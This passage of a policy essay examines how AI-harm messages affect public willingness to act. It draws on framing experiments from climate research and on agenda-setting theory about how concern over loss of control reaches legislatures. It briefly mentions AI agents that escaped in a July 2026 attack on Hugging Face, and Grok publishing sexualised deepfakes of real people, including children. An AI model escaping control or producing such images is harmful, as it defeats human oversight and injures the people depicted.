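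The British trial, which Social Change Lab published in March 2026, had 3,467 adult participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about different harms and scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

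According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the same organisation found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The two results can both be right, because one is about concern and the other about action. People may fear autonomous weapons more than data centres but think they could stop a data centre. In 2025, local opposition in the United States held up more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction, while the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to London in February 2026.

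Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had found much the same order when they tested messages on 1,063 people, with jobs and children scoring highest and existential risk lowest. They suggest that existential risk scored lowest because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate accelerating growth, and can't picture themselves in the story. Most of the team work for campaigning organisations that favour concrete messages, but Social Change Lab's larger, randomised trial had similar results.

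These results weaken one version of the displacement argument. If few people would sign a petition about extinction anyway, a government that talks about chatbots and jobs diverts little public pressure from that risk. Politicians have been more receptive to concerns about extinction. ControlAI, a British campaign with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred members of parliament from several parties to back action on AI safety. Those politicians could still lose interest if ministers talked only about growth, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect that change.

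The trials also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which made loss of control much easier to picture. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in the weeks after the attack, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions to messages about AI. The message that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moved to the escaped agents, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and people who agree to discuss AI for an evening aren't typical voters. Still, campaigners who want to talk about children and those who want to talk about catastrophe could use the same speech.

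### Whether an economic reason persuades people

Social Change Lab varied the harm, whereas the innovation frame changes the reason for preventing it. Researchers have tested that kind of change mostly on climate policy. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016), Bain and colleagues surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who thought climate action would also advance the economy and science, or make their society more caring, were more willing to act, even if they doubted that climate change was real.

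The same year, Bernauer and McGrath reported two experiments with 1,664 Americans in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. They randomly assigned people to read a justification of climate policy based on reducing climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or, in one experiment, health, then measured support for policy, personal intentions, and willingness to act as citizens. None of the other justifications did reliably better than the usual one about risk. Among people who doubted that climate change was serious, some of the estimates were negative, though they could have been due to chance.

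The two studies differ partly because they ask different questions. Bain and colleagues measured what people already believed, and someone may believe in the economic benefits of climate action because they already want it. Bernauer and McGrath tested whether reading a short text would change anything, which is much closer to what a minister does by adding a sentence about growth to a speech. Bernauer and McGrath also argue that people have heard so many claims about climate change that one more paragraph makes little difference, except perhaps to those who know little about the subject or have weak views.

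That exception matters for AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They found limited knowledge of AI and automation, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action. People who know little may be easier to persuade in either direction, so an economic frame might have changed opinions about AI in 2024 more than opinions about climate. The effect on opinions about AI would probably be smaller after two more years of news about it.

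Most experiments also leave out opponents' replies. McCright and colleagues (2016) quote the view that Americans respond deeply to "competitiveness, leadership, ingenuity, and innovation". They tested four reasons for climate action, including economic opportunity and national security, with and without a message denying climate change. The reasons had little or no effect on belief in climate change, while the denial message lowered it, especially among conservatives. Supporters of AI safety who talk about growth should expect similar opposition, because companies can reply that a proposed rule would slow growth.

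Later and larger tests mostly found small effects. In a study published in February 2026, researchers tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects hardly differed by party. None increased donations. Researchers writing for Resilience, a website on sustainability, describe a test of climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message was very effective at getting people to share information, which takes little effort.

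In Britain, at least, most people don't seem to need an economic reason to support AI safety. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity in six trade-offs, and they chose safety in all six. In another poll of 1,928 adults, reported in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that companies shouldn't release AI products until someone had proved them safe, even if this slowed things down. Almost three quarters would restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds even if those uses brought economic benefits. The 89% is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements in polls, but people also favoured safety when *UK Compass* asked them to choose.

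Opinion was also moving slowly against AI before the summer's incidents. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that between October 2023 and June 2026 the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% to 52%. Government talk about AI and growth over those years didn't stop the rise. The innovation frame's popularity therefore probably comes from groups such as finance ministers, investors and companies rather than from voters.

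Bernauer and McGrath also warn that if governments and campaigners put their limited time, money and political capital into economic arguments that may not work, they have less for explaining the risk itself. This could happen to AI safety even if the public stayed just as worried about catastrophe, because campaigners' effort is limited.

### From surveys to ministers

These experiments can't show how the innovation frame affects ministers, budgets or laws. Participants read a message once, for a few minutes, whereas an official reads the same justification for years in briefings and budget requests, and may have to meet targets based on it. Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* similarly argues that citizens' daily experience of public services such as universal health care shapes their support for shared goods more than messages do. By that reasoning,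 reporting on adoption every year would affect how a testing institute's staff think more than any slogan would.

Public opinion also has an uncertain effect on policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions. After accounting for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no separate influence. Other political scientists replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Either way, a ministry could cut research on loss of control while public concern about it stayed the same, and a survey of that concern would not show the cut.

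### How issues reach a legislature

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues get legislatures' attention by interviewing people in and around the US federal government about health and transport. He concluded that an issue gets taken up when three things come together: a problem that officials recognise, a proposal that could work, and a favourable political mood. This moment, which he called a policy window, passes quickly, often because people feel they have dealt with the problem or because something else has happened.

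Specialists therefore have to prepare proposals before anyone wants them. NIST's workshop on AI incidents, for example, took place two months before the attack on Hugging Face made the subject urgent. If presenting AI safety as innovation leads officials to stop preparing some remedies, such as limits on how fast AI develops, those remedies won't be ready when there is a chance to adopt them.

Kingdon also described spillover, when success on one subject helps a neighbouring one. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, supporters moved on to trucking, and Congress deregulated much of that industry two years later. People who say that a law on chatbots for children could lead to rules for frontier models are hoping for spillover, the opposite of displacement.

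In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy changes in bursts. Legislators can't follow everything, so they leave most subjects to small groups of specialists, who change policy a little at a time. This lasts as long as outsiders accept the specialists' picture of the subject. If that picture changes, party leaders, courts and other committees get involved, and policy may change a great deal in a few years.

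Their main example is nuclear power. In the 1950s Americans associated it with progress and cheap energy, and left it to a friendly committee of Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the industry as well as regulating it. From the late 1960s, opponents drew attention to its dangers and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

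Presenting AI safety as innovation could affect AI the way talk of progress affected nuclear power. A subject associated with growth tends to stay with the ministry responsible for growth. Loss of control might then get little attention for years, without anyone deciding to neglect it, until critics got a hearing elsewhere. In the United States, they got one in California and New York. The example of nuclear power also suggests that critics can get a hearing before a disaster happens.

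Legislators have been giving AI more attention, though they started from almost none. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and about nine times the 2016 figure. Boffa and colleagues found that AI was still hardly present in party platforms. The count of mentions doesn't distinguish speeches about deepfakes from speeches about pathogens, so it can't show whether attention to one harm reduced attention to another. It does suggest that the total attention shared among AI harms was growing in these years.

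A shock can change within weeks which harm gets priority. In early 2026 Grok, xAI's chatbot, published sexualised deepfake images of real people, including children. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, Indonesia then temporarily blocked the chatbot, India gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful AI content once it was identified, and Britain promised to bring AI chatbots under its Online Safety Act. Social Change Lab was running its trial at about this time, and its researchers noticed that anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers in the week the scandal peaked.

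The British law grew out of the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for years to make platforms responsible. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and ministers have extended it several times since, so concern about one child's death led to rules on many other online harms. But that concern has spread mostly to similar harms, and the Act doesn't require an AI developer to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.
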